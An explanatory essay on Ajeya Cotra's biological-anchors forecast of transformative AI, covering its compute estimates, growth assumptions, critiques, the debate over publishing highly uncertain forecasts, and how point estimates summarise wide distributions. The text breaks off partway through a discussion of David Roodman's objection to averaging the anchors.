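# Whether to publish a compute-based AI timeline forecast when its assumptions differ by orders of magnitude

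## What a compute-based timeline forecast is and why its publication is disputed

A compute-based timeline forecast estimates when AI will reach a given level of capability from the amount of computation needed to train such a system. The forecaster estimates that amount, projects how much computation developers will be able to buy each year, and finds the year when they can buy enough. Versions of the idea circulated in the 1990s, when writers such as Ray Kurzweil compared the falling price of computers with guesses at the human brain's computing power. The best-known modern version comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra 2020), commonly known as Bio Anchors, bases its estimates of the required computation on quantities from biology.

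These forecasts measure computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of the kind that computer chips perform. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took on the order of 10²³ FLOP. Because the numbers are so large, forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so two estimates three orders of magnitude apart differ by a factor of 1,000. FLOP per second is a different quantity, which measures the speed of a machine or a brain.

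Researchers keep finding ways to train systems of the same quality with less computation, so raw FLOP counts understate progress. Forecasters therefore use effective compute, which is the FLOP of a training run multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. A developer who uses ten times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient has thirty times the effective compute.

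Cotra's milestone is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, she defined this more precisely as the economy doubling every two and a half years, compared with about every 25 years now. Because that definition doesn't specify what the software looks like, her calculation uses a stand-in, a single trained model that would have this effect if people put copies of it to work everywhere.

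### From biology to FLOP

Cotra started from the computing power of the human brain, which her colleague Joe Carlsmith had put between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. She took 10¹⁵ as the central figure, reasoning that the brain has up to 10¹⁵ synapses, that each fires about once a second, and that each firing is equivalent to one to ten FLOP. Human designs tend to be less efficient than evolved ones (she compared cameras with eyes), but a transformative model need not do everything a brain does. Weighing both, she settled on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for the model, ten times her central figure for the brain.

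That is the cost of running the model. Training costs far more, and Cotra estimated it with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

F is the computation the model performs per second of its experience, here 10¹⁶. P is the number of parameters, the network's adjustable values, with a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴. K·P^α is the number of data points needed to set the parameters. Cotra estimated α at about 0.8 from how data requirements had grown with the size of existing models. H is the horizon length, the time the model must act before it gets a signal of success or failure. A language model guessing the next word gets its signal at once. In the strategy game StarCraft, the signal may come after a ten-minute match, and under natural selection it comes after years, when an animal has or has not reproduced.

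The terms in the formula other than H multiply to roughly 10³⁰ FLOP per second of horizon, so the compute requirement is proportional to H. Cotra thought any horizon from one second to several years was plausible, and called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. She treated short, medium and long horizons as separate hypotheses.

Three further anchors reach a training cost by other routes:

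- The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs between birth and about age 32, which is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, or 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra thought this far too low as it stood, since existing models already needed many human lifetimes of experience to learn much less than a human does. She multiplied it by about 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her own words.
- For the genome anchor she kept the brain's computing power but cut the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in the human genome, with a horizon of one to 32 years.
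- The evolution anchor is the total computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took the average ancestor to be something like a nematode worm performing 10⁴ FLOP per second, with 10²¹ of them alive at any moment, over 10¹⁶ seconds. The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Before combining them, she ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP and discounted levels from there up to 10²⁷, less heavily the higher they were. DeepMind had used 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, its StarCraft program, for about $1 million, so if a training run of that size were enough, some company would presumably have done it already. This correction removed about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and pushed its median to 10²⁸.

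| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | One brain from birth to adulthood, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
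| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than evolution | no estimate | 10% |

The medians alone span 13 orders of magnitude. Cotra told Filan that the range is about 22 orders of magnitude when the wide distribution around each median is included.

She combined the anchors' distributions into one, weighting each by her probability that its anchor came closest to the true minimum. The long horizon was her cautious default. She thought it about 80% likely that this hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and divided that 80% among them by judgement. She called the weights the most subjective part of the exercise, and most of the criticism she had received by 2021 was about them. When she tried equal weights as a check, the median year hardly changed,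 but the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years was quite different.

### From FLOP to a year

Three growth forecasts turn the requirement into a date.

The first two determine the supply of compute. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Cotra assumed the price would halve every two and a half years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and spending to double every two years after that until it neared a ceiling of 1% of the largest economy's output. On these figures, a developer could buy 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. By 2040, a developer with $100 billion to spend could buy about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. That is far above the lifetime anchor and close to the short horizon's starting figure, but four orders of magnitude below the medium horizon's.

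Better algorithms reduce the computation required. Cotra's main evidence was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, which found that the computation needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. She assumed slower progress, with a halving every two to three and a half years depending on the anchor, because researchers can tune their methods to a well-defined benchmark but not yet to a transformative task. She also wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends", and her estimate of that progress proved the weakest of her inputs. Scott Alexander, a blogger who has reviewed the report twice, writes in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that John Crox checked such forecasts in 2025 against data from the years since 2020, and that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year rather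 than the 3.6-fold she expected.

The forecast probability for a given year is the share of the requirement distribution, after algorithmic savings, that lies below the amount of compute a developer can afford to buy that year. The 10% assigned to "none of these" never adds to this probability, because Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century in that case.

*Biological Anchors*, Alexander's first review (2022), summarised the result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computation, lists the same forecast as 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. These are the probabilities that someone could afford the training run by each date. Cotra used them as a proxy for arrival and explained why this could be wrong in either direction. A collection of specialised systems might transform the economy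 sooner, and a shortage of suitable data or training environments might delay arrival after the computation became affordable.

She also supplied a conservative and an aggressive version alongside her best guess. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the figures for 2036 as 2% (conservative), 18% (best guess) and 45% (aggressive).

### The release in September 2020

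Cotra shared the report in September 2020 as a folder of Google documents, with a short post on the forum LessWrong, *Draft report on AI timelines*, asking for comments. She warned that the numbers were "very much in flux" and that the report might contain errors. She asked readers not to spread it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter, because the conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. A notice at the top of the documents repeats the request and adds that the report had not been officially published. Anyone with the link could still open the text, the Python code and a spreadsheet for entering other assumptions.

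Within a year, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, had summarized the draft for lay readers in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), which reprinted a chart from the report. Alexander's first review followed a few months later and gave the three headline probabilities in its opening paragraphs.

### The objection and the carbon fibre report

Alexander's second review, in 2026, defended much of the method but granted that its forecast date was about twenty years too late. In the comments on a LessWrong reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, one reader argued against publication. The commenter saw some value in the original work if done privately, by people fully aware of its limits, but thought "it's a mistake to try to publish an estimate with that many caveats."

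The commenter had faced a similar choice on a smaller scale in 2015, while working on a report that was meant to estimate the size of the 2025 market for carbon fibre composites in cars. Different reasonable assumptions gave answers that differed by a factor of more than 1,000. The commenter persuaded the bosses that no available estimate would help anyone make a decision. The introduction of the finished report explained this, and most of the rest was a flowchart of the ways the market might develop, with advice on how to respond to possible events.

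This is one person's recollection, and the commenter doesn't give the scenarios' figures or say how readers used the flowchart. The parallel is also looser than it looks, because the carbon fibre estimates differed by a factor of 1,000 in the final answer, the size of the market, while the enormous spread in Bio Anchors is in an intermediate quantity, the FLOP requirement. The supply of computation grows exponentially, so the spread in years is much smaller, with 21 years between the 10% date and the 50% date. Someone could therefore agree with everything the commenter did in 2015 and still think a median year is worth publishing.

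Under the commenter's test, the number had to be useless for decisions as well as widely uncertain. Cotra told Filan that Open Philanthropy mainly cared whether transformative AI had a serious chance, at least 10% or so, of arriving by about 2036. If it did, that would justify moving money towards AI risk and betting on particular institutions and techniques. A very wide distribution can answer a question like that, at least if the probabilities it gives to early dates are sound, and those are the probabilities that the weights on the anchors affect most.

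The commenter did not object to public forecasts in general. The same comment praises *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that puts dates on AI progress, for its openness about what its approach can and cannot support.

### What "publishing" can mean

People on both sides of this dispute use "publish" to mean different things. In the narrowest sense, it means giving a single year, such as 2052, which is easy to repeat but does not show the 22 orders of magnitude of uncertainty behind it. It can also mean giving a full distribution, with odds for every year, which does show the uncertainty, although readers can still quote only the median. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky instead values the method for the limits it puts on plausible dates.

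An author can also release an adjustable model and let readers supply their own assumptions. Alexander supplied his own in Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022. He changed the weights, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth of hers and altered several growth rates, which moved the median from 2052 to about 2065. He learned more about the forecast this way than he could have from the original median alone, but the exercise took an afternoon's work, and most people who come across a forecast will never open the spreadsheet.

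Circulating a draft to reviewers is different again, since the purpose is to find mistakes before anyone relies on the result. Cotra released her forecast for this purpose, but it was on the open web and contained a distribution, a median and a working model. Through her request about graphics, she tried to keep the numbers and the caveats together once other people had the files. The commenter had the same worry but was stricter, withholding a number from the carbon fibre report while still publishing the analysis.

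A private memo would have avoided the problem of stray graphics and been enough for Open Philanthropy's own question about 2036. But Cotra told Filan that a good case for AI within ten to twenty years was also "persuasion relevant", because the foundation wanted to bring other people into the work and they would need to see the argument.

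## How orders of magnitude in compute turn into years

Suppose that training a transformative model takes a thousand times more effective compute than any developer can afford today. How long the wait lasts depends on how fast the affordable amount grows. If it grows by a factor g each year, it has grown by g^T after T years, and the wait ends when g^T equals 10^N, where N is the gap in orders of magnitude. Taking logarithms gives

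T = N / log₁₀(g)

Growth by a factor of g each year adds log₁₀(g) orders of magnitude per year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* puts the growth that Cotra expected at 3.6x a year, or 0.56 orders of magnitude, so a gap of three orders of magnitude takes about 5.4 years to close. At the 10.7x a year that Crox found, the same gap takes 2.9 years.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Three orders | Twenty orders |
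|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5x | 5.7 | 17 | 114 |
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| 3.6x | 1.8 | 5.4 | 36 |
| 5x | 1.4 | 4.3 | 29 |
| 10.7x | 1.0 | 2.9 | 19 |

Twenty orders of magnitude in FLOP cover nearly the full width of Cotra's distribution of compute requirements. At the growth rates she and Crox used, that range corresponds to between two and four decades.

The growth factor is a product of several trends, so their contributions add when measured in orders of magnitude. Under Cotra's settings for the years after 2025, cheaper hardware contributes 0.12 orders a year, rising spending 0.15, and better algorithms between 0.09 and 0.15. The total is roughly 0.4 orders a year, so three orders take seven or eight years. This is growth of 2.3x to 2.6x a year, slower than the 3.6x in Alexander's comparison.

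Cotra also expected growth in compute to slow. Once spending reaches its ceiling, it can rise only as fast as the largest economy, at about 3% a year, and each additional order of magnitude of compute then takes 3.5 to 4.6 years instead of 2.4 to 2.8. According to Epoch AI, hardware also stops improving after prices have fallen by six orders of magnitude. The same error in the compute requirement therefore shifts the forecast by more years late in the century than early in it.

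### Why a market size is different

The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the computation needed for transformative AI, so a thousandfold spread in that requirement moves the date by about five years if compute grows 3.6x a year. In contrast, a supplier facing the same spread in market size, such as $10 million to $10 billion, can't tell whether to build a factory. These dollar figures are invented, but they have the same spread as the carbon fibre estimates.

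The logarithm turns a disagreement about orders of magnitude into one about years, but the number of years also depends on the growth rate. Suppose the carbon fibre analysts had been asked when the market would reach $1 billion, and had disagreed a thousandfold about its starting size. If the market grew by 20% a year, their answers would have differed by 38 years, which is hardly more useful to the supplier. Compute forecasts avoid this problem only as long as compute grows very fast.

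A five-year error also matters for some purposes. Open Philanthropy's question about 2036 covered sixteen years, so a mistake of three orders of magnitude in the compute requirement would have shifted the forecast by about a third of that period.

### How fast compute is growing and when it may slow

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that raw training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. If algorithms also become three times as efficient each year, as in the figures Alexander takes from Crox, effective compute grows about 15x a year. The lower figure of 10.7x combines the same algorithmic gain with raw growth of 3.6x a year.

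Some of this growth comes from longer training runs, which developers have been extending by about 1.4x a year. Epoch AI expects this to stop around 2027 (90% interval: 2025 to 2029), because runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. Growth of 5x a year would then fall to about 3.6x, unless developers made up the difference by using more chips.

The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs. In an October 2026 item in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You report that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023. The leading companies have outpaced the supply by taking a larger share of it, which can't go on for long. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%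 of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year from a 20% share while the world total triples, they will hold about 80% of it within five years.

From then on, their growth would depend on total production. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI calculates that keeping up 4x growth would mean more than doubling that spending every year, even with better chips. The group considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The two companies showed little sign of slowing down in November 2026, when Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

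If spending on the largest runs stopped growing, raw compute would grow only through better chips. Their performance per dollar has improved by 1.49x a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI, which is very close to the rate in the top row of the table, where three orders of magnitude take 17 years. Algorithmic progress at 3x a year would cut that to under five years. It is doubtful that algorithms would keep improving that fast, though, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, a 2022 LessWrong post, similarly suggests that a cautious view of hardware may call for a cautious view of algorithms.

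Over longer periods, the cost of chip factories may matter. A commenter on that post who worked in the semiconductor industry noted that the price of a leading factory doubles about every four years, while the world economy takes about 25 years to double. If both trends held, a single factory would cost the whole world's annual output by about 2080. Another commenter replied that output per factory had risen with its price, so the cost per chip had stayed fairly steady. Neither trend can continue unchanged until 2080, and Cotra's probabilities for the second half of the century depend on what replaces them.

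### An error in the growth rate changes every date

At 3.6x growth per year, an error of three orders of magnitude in the compute requirement moves the forecast by 5.4 years, whether the whole gap is five orders or fifteen. An error in the growth rate has a larger effect when the gap is larger, because it changes the time needed for every order of magnitude. Alexander puts the gap at about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years to close at 3.6x and 12 years at 10.7x. He uses the same figure to argue that the choice between horizon lengths matters less than algorithmic progress, which compounds.

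By his numbers, Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate was 200%, so her forecast fell behind by a factor of 2.3 each year. Over ten years that compounds to a factor of more than 4,000, a larger error than the thousandfold disagreements about the brain.

The growth rate of compute also directly affects near-term probabilities. A LessWrong commenter who defended the report (and disclosed being married to Cotra) said its distribution puts roughly 5% on each order of magnitude. Multiplying that by the orders of magnitude gained per year gives the chance of crossing the threshold in any one year, which is 2.8% at 3.6x annual growth, 5.1% at 10.7x and 0.9% at 1.5x. Over a decade, those become 28%, 51% and 9%. This calculation treats the distribution as flat, which it isn't. Still, a forecaster who is entirely right about the brain could give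 a funder the wrong answer about the next ten years by assuming the wrong growth rate.

### Which assumptions move the forecast

Cotra meant her conservative and aggressive settings as the limits of what she could see herself defending, so they don't form a confidence interval.

| Setting | Chance by 2036 | Median year | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | about 2090 | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | about 2050 | 80% |
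| Aggressive | 45% | about 2040 | 90% |

The probability for 2036 rises more than twentyfold from the conservative to the aggressive settings, while the probability for 2100 rises by half. For 2036, the best guess is well above the 10% that Open Philanthropy was looking for and the conservative estimate is far below it, so the choice of settings determines whether the forecast reaches that threshold. Aggressive settings move the median date ten years earlier and conservative ones move it forty years later, as one would expect if each order of magnitude takes longer to gain later in the century.

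Nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger, varied one input at a time and concluded that the forecast in Cotra's report depended mostly on Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper and denser chips. Cotra forecast that hardware would improve by almost seven orders of magnitude by the end of the century, which gave a 78% chance of transformative AI by 2100. The chance fell to 66% with about five orders of magnitude of improvement and 52% with about three, and it was still 34% if hardware never improved beyond 2020 levels.

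Dan Luu later misread these figures in an essay on the accuracy of futurists, taking the 34% to apply to a 144-fold improvement in hardware when it assumed no improvement. On that reading, a further sixfold improvement raised the probability by 18 percentage points, and Luu called the model's output nonsensical. Luu corrected the essay after the commenter married to Cotra pointed out the mistake. Read correctly, the figures rise by about six or seven percentage points for each order of magnitude in hardware, as they should when the distribution is spread thinly over twenty orders of magnitude.

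It is harder to settle whether the result counts against the model. The commenter argued that seven orders of magnitude is an enormous range for a single input, since physics sets an upper limit on hardware and ordinary engineering progress sets a lower one. The commenter also argued that the effect on 10- and 20-year forecasts is far smaller, and the arithmetic supports this second point, because at Cotra's rate hardware contributes only 1.2 orders in the first decade. Alexander regards continued hardware progress as one background assumption among many. He gives nostalgebraist more credit for noting in an aside that the 34% left after removing Moore's law depended on Cotra's forecast for algorithms, the weakest of her inputs.

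A forecasting tournament, run by the Forecasting Research Institute from June to October 2022, provided a more independent test. Of its 169 participants, 80 were "superforecasters", people with a strong record on earlier questions. Some of the tournament's questions resembled inputs to Cotra's model, though participants weren't asked to judge the model itself. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* puts their median answers into the model and keeps Cotra's distribution of compute requirements.

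| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Computation needed halves every | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |

The superforecasters' inputs moved the median from about 2050 to about 2090. Their most aggressive inputs gave about 2065, and their most conservative gave a date after 2100. So two groups could agree completely about the brain and evolution and still publish medians forty years apart. Slower growth in spending accounted for more of the shift than any other input. On the superforecasters' figures for spending and prices, raw compute grows about 1.3x a year, so three orders of magnitude take 27 years instead of the 12 implied by Cotra's figures.

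The tournament inputs work better as a test of the model than as a rival forecast. By 2023, training runs had already cost more than the $35 million forecast for 2024. The questions also didn't exactly match Cotra's inputs, since the one about algorithms covered a single image-recognition benchmark and the one about hardware used retail prices, which large companies don't pay. The superforecasters didn't accept the model's conclusions either. When asked directly, they gave a median 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, while the model gives about 35% with their inputs. Those inputs are still compatible with very early dates if the compute requirement is low, as Hadshar notes, because slow growth adds little delay when the gap is small.

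### When errors cancel

When several rough guesses are multiplied together, their errors can partly cancel, because some guesses will be too high and others too low. Suppose an estimate is the product of five guesses, each independently wrong by a factor of two in a random direction. Each error is 0.3 orders of magnitude. Independent errors add like the steps of a random walk, so the typical total error is √5 × 0.3, or 0.67 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of about 4.7. If all five errors pointed the same way, the estimate would be off by a factor of 32.

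A critic of Bio Anchors on LessWrong estimated the number of car dealerships in the United States from four guesses: 300 million people each buy a car every five years, a sale takes two hours of a salesperson's time, a salesperson spends 2,000 hours a year selling, and a dealership employs ten salespeople. This gives 6,000 dealerships, but the real figure is about 60,000. The errors were likely in the time per sale, which is probably four to six hours, and the number of salespeople per dealership, which is probably three to five. Both errors made the estimate too low, so they compounded.

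The method also fails if one guess is very bad. If four guesses are each off by a factor of two and the fifth by a factor of 1,000, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1,150, barely more than the fifth guess alone. The horizon length is a guess of this kind in Cotra's calculation for the brain-sized networks. Its range spans eight orders of magnitude, so estimating the other factors carefully can't narrow the product much.

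Bio Anchors also averages across its anchors. Alexander observes that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors offset each other. The LessWrong critic found this unconvincing and compared it to an economist's growth forecast with a sensible middle, a bottom tenth based on the Second Coming, and a top tenth based on the arrival of aliens. The critic argued that a prime minister would reasonably start to doubt the middle of that forecast as well.

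The comparison is partly right, though its author admits it is deliberately unfair to Cotra. Averaging many measurements of one quantity reduces noise. But the anchors are competing hypotheses, and at most one can be closest to the truth, so averaging them keeps the centre steady without making it more accurate. Averaging doesn't help with the tails, because most of the probability for the 2020s and 2030s comes from the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and nothing offsets a mistake about either one in those years.

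Errors in the growth inputs were even less likely to cancel out. Cotra entered each trend as a single value, so the final distribution didn't reflect her uncertainty about it. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that this made the model overconfident. Alexander notes that when the trends turned out differently, the smaller errors were in the same direction as the large error in algorithmic progress.

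### How much the distribution tells someone who was already unsure

*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* also uses the single values to question what readers gain from the result. Its author thought before 2020 that transformative AI was "very roughly 10 to 100 years away", and still thought so after reading the report. Cotra's distribution is about that wide, with 10% of its probability in the first eleven years and more than 20% left after 2100. The post adds that hardware prices had recently been halving about every 3.5 years, where Cotra assumed 2.5, and gives an 80% chance that her hardware milestones were too optimistic. After fifty years at the slower rate, a dollar would buy 1.7 orders of magnitude less compute than she assumed. Going by nostalgebraist's figures, that lowers the probability of transformative AI by 2100 by about ten percentage points.

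Allowing for uncertainty about growth would widen the distribution further, and the post's author expected it to shift the distribution later too. A reader objected that extra uncertainty also adds probability at the early end, which should raise the chance of transformative AI by 2030. Both effects occur, but the delay is larger because the wait is the gap divided by the growth rate. If the gap is twelve orders of magnitude and growth might be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 order a year, the wait is 48, 24 or 12 years. Halving the middle rate adds 24 years, while doubling it removes only 12. Still, a funder's decisions are most sensitive to the early end, where Cotra's model turned out to put too little probability.

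Even the post's author accepted that the report was a good answer to people such as the economist Robin Hanson, who had put advanced AI centuries away. A commenter on *Draft report on AI timelines* defends it much more strongly, comparing Cotra's framework to a climate model rather than a simple extension of a temperature chart. The commenter points out that someone who believes data will be the bottleneck can use the same framework with a higher requirement and a slower rate of decline. This is a fair defence of the framework, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a reader who began with a range of 10 to 100 years ends with much the same range.

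The far end of the distribution may also be less reliable than it looks. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that the evolution anchor counts the computation done by animals' nervous systems but leaves out their environment. Anyone rerunning evolution would have to simulate that too, just as a program learning Go needs a board to play on. Cotra had considered this, and noted that in the video games used to train AI, running the game takes about as much compute as running the player. She thought the player would probably still account for most of the compute.

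One commenter on the Forum post tried to estimate how much compute a simulated Earth would need. Cotra's figure for all nervous systems is 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so simulating the environment could use 4 × 10²⁴ without changing the total much. That is about 10¹² FLOP per second for each 10-by-10-metre square of the Earth's surface, roughly the power of a good graphics card, which the commenter thought was probably enough. Allocating one card's worth of compute to each of the 10²¹ nematodes instead would raise the requirement by about seven orders of magnitude.

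Adding seven orders of magnitude to the evolution anchor hardly changes Cotra's headline forecast, because the anchor contributes almost nothing before the middle of the century. The addition matters much more to anyone who treats evolution as a ceiling, meaning an amount of computation that would surely be enough. Her settings imply that, once spending has reached its limit, seven more orders of magnitude take 25 to 32 years. The wait would be longer if the algorithmic savings seen in neural networks don't apply to simulating an environment, and another commenter doubted that they would apply at all.

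## What a single number can say about a very wide range

Someone who accepts that transformative AI is 10 to 100 years away may still want one year to plan around, called a point estimate. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best point estimate depends on how errors are penalized. If the penalty grows with the square of the error, so that missing by ten years is a hundred times as bad as missing by one, the best estimate is the mean. If the penalty is proportional to the error, the best estimate is the median. Raising the estimate slightly brings it closer to every outcome above it and takes it further from every outcome below, so the expected penalty is lowest when half the probability lies on each side. If every miss is equally bad, however large, the best estimate is roughly the mode.

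The mean, median and mode of a symmetrical bell curve are the same number. They differ when a quantity ranges over orders of magnitude, because the high values are much further from the middle than the low ones.

### One distribution, several best answers

Take a lognormal quantity, meaning one whose logarithm follows a bell curve, with a median of 100 and a 90% range of three orders of magnitude, from about 3 to 3,160. The standard deviation σ of its natural logarithm is then 2.1. The other two summaries follow from the median:

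mean = median × e^(σ²/2) ≈ 906

mode = median × e^(−σ²) ≈ 1.2

| What an error costs | Best single answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The square of the error | Mean | 906 |
| The size of the error | Median | 100 |
| The same for every miss | Mode | 1.2 |
| Nine times as much per unit if the answer is too low | 90th percentile | about 1,480 |
| The error as a percentage of the true value | Median after weighting small values more heavily | 1.2 |

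The mean is about 745 times the mode. Both are calculated correctly, but either would mislead a reader who took it for a typical value. The true value has an 85% chance of being below the mean and a 98% chance of being above the mode. The mean is so high because the top 5% of outcomes account for about two thirds of it.

The mode also depends on the scale. If the same quantity is measured in orders of magnitude, the peak is at 100. That is also the best answer if a forecast counts as correct whenever it falls within a factor of two of the truth. Gneiting reports this standard from research on survival times, where a prediction of two months counts as correct if the patient dies between one and four months later.

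The last row of the table matters for commercial forecasts because, in three surveys of businesses and other organisations between 1995 and 2007, 44% to 52% of respondents judged their forecasts by percentage error. An analyst judged that way on a market as uncertain as the one for carbon fibre would score best by publishing a figure close to the bottom of the range.

Gneiting simulates 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset, whose value averages about 1, to show how much the choice of error measure can distort a comparison of forecasters. A "statistician" knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true mean each day. An "optimist" always says 5 and a "pessimist" always says 0.05. The statistician has the lowest squared error, but the pessimist narrowly wins on absolute error (0.96 against 0.97) and easily on percentage error. When the error is divided by the forecast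 instead of the outcome, the optimist wins. Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance how they will be scored, or asking them for a named summary such as the mean or the median, since two forecasters with identical beliefs can otherwise publish different numbers.

Dates are easier to summarise than FLOP. If the compute requirement is lognormal and compute grows at a steady rate, the arrival date follows a bell curve, and its mean, median and mode agree. Cotra's forecast is less tidy, because growth slows later in the century and 10% of the probability has no date attached. It therefore has no mean year at all. The median survives, since it requires only that the undated outcomes come after it. (The mode is a different year again, and some press coverage of *AI 2027* confused the two.)

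A median year suits readers for whom preparing a year too early is as bad as preparing a year too late. For a funder preparing for AI risk, being late may be worse. If each year late is nine times as bad as each year early, the best single year to plan for is the one with a 10% chance that transformative AI arrives before it. In Alexander's summary of Cotra's forecast, that year is 2031, while the median is 2052.

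### Multiplying best guesses

A compute requirement is a product of several uncertain factors, and so is the number of civilisations in the galaxy. The Drake equation estimates that number by multiplying seven quantities, including the rate at which stars form, the fraction of suitable planets where life begins, and how long a detectable civilisation lasts. People who use a best guess for each quantity often get a large number, yet astronomers have found no other civilisations. This conflict is the Fermi paradox. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) argues that the paradox comes from using best guesses.

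"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses a toy example in which the chance that intelligent life arises around a star is the product of nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. The best guess for each factor is 0.1, which makes the product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But when each factor is instead drawn at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy is empty 21.45% of the time.

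The average number of civilisations is 100 whether the factors are fixed at their best guesses or allowed to vary, because the mean of a product of independent factors is the product of their means. But when the factors vary, the median is only about nine. A few draws in which most factors are high raise the average, while in many others several low factors bring the product close to zero. Multiplying the best guesses gave the correct mean, but people were using it to answer a question about the lower tail.

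Sandberg and colleagues gathered dozens of published estimates from the Drake equation, which ran from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸ civilisations. They picked a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values together, and repeated the process. They also ran the calculation using their own judgement of what scientists know about each factor. For most factors, they spread the probability evenly over orders of magnitude, such as 100 to 10 billion years for a civilisation's lifetime. For the rate at which life begins, they used a lognormal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

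| Expected civilisations in the galaxy | Resampled literature | Authors' distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median | 100 | 0.32 |
| Chance of fewer than one | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Someone who published only the mean would report tens of millions of civilisations from a model that gives about even odds of none.

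The result depends heavily on the factor for the origin of life. With every other factor fixed at its most optimistic published value, the model still gave a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum reran the model with a range for that factor taken from the literature, as for the other factors. The chance of being alone in the galaxy stayed near 50%, but the chance of being alone in the observable universe fell to 0.004%. The critic also objected that a fraction can't exceed one but can be arbitrarily small, so admitting more uncertainty about it nearly always makes life look rarer. The answer therefore still depends on the author's judgement when distributions replace single values, but other people can see that judgement in the width of each distribution and change it.

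The same thing happens to a compute forecast made from central values. Suppose a forecaster used the median requirement for Cotra's medium horizon, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, and her single values for growth. No developer could afford that much compute by 2036, even after savings from better algorithms, so the forecast would give a zero chance of arrival by then. Cotra's distributions of requirements give an 18% chance. She avoided the error of using a single value for the requirement, but not for the growth trends.

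### Averaging models that contradict each other

David Roodman reviewed Cotra's draft in April 2020 and objected to how it combined the anchors. He wrote that they contradict one another, although in principle they all measure the same thing. Averaging their distributions ignores the fact that they should agree. The standard Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their distributions together at each point and rescale the result so that it sums to one.

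The two rules can give very different results. Suppose one hypothesis centres on 10³¹ FLOP and another on 10³⁸, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and that they get equal weight. Averaging produces two humps with a valley between them. The median is 10³⁴·⁵, in the valley, although the averaged distribution gives only a 2% chance to the whole range from 10³⁴ to 10³⁵. It is a number that neither hypothesis supports. It is also unstable, because changing the weights from 55:45 to 45:55 moves it from about 10³³ to 10³⁶. (Cotra's hypotheses overlap more than these, so her median was steadier.)

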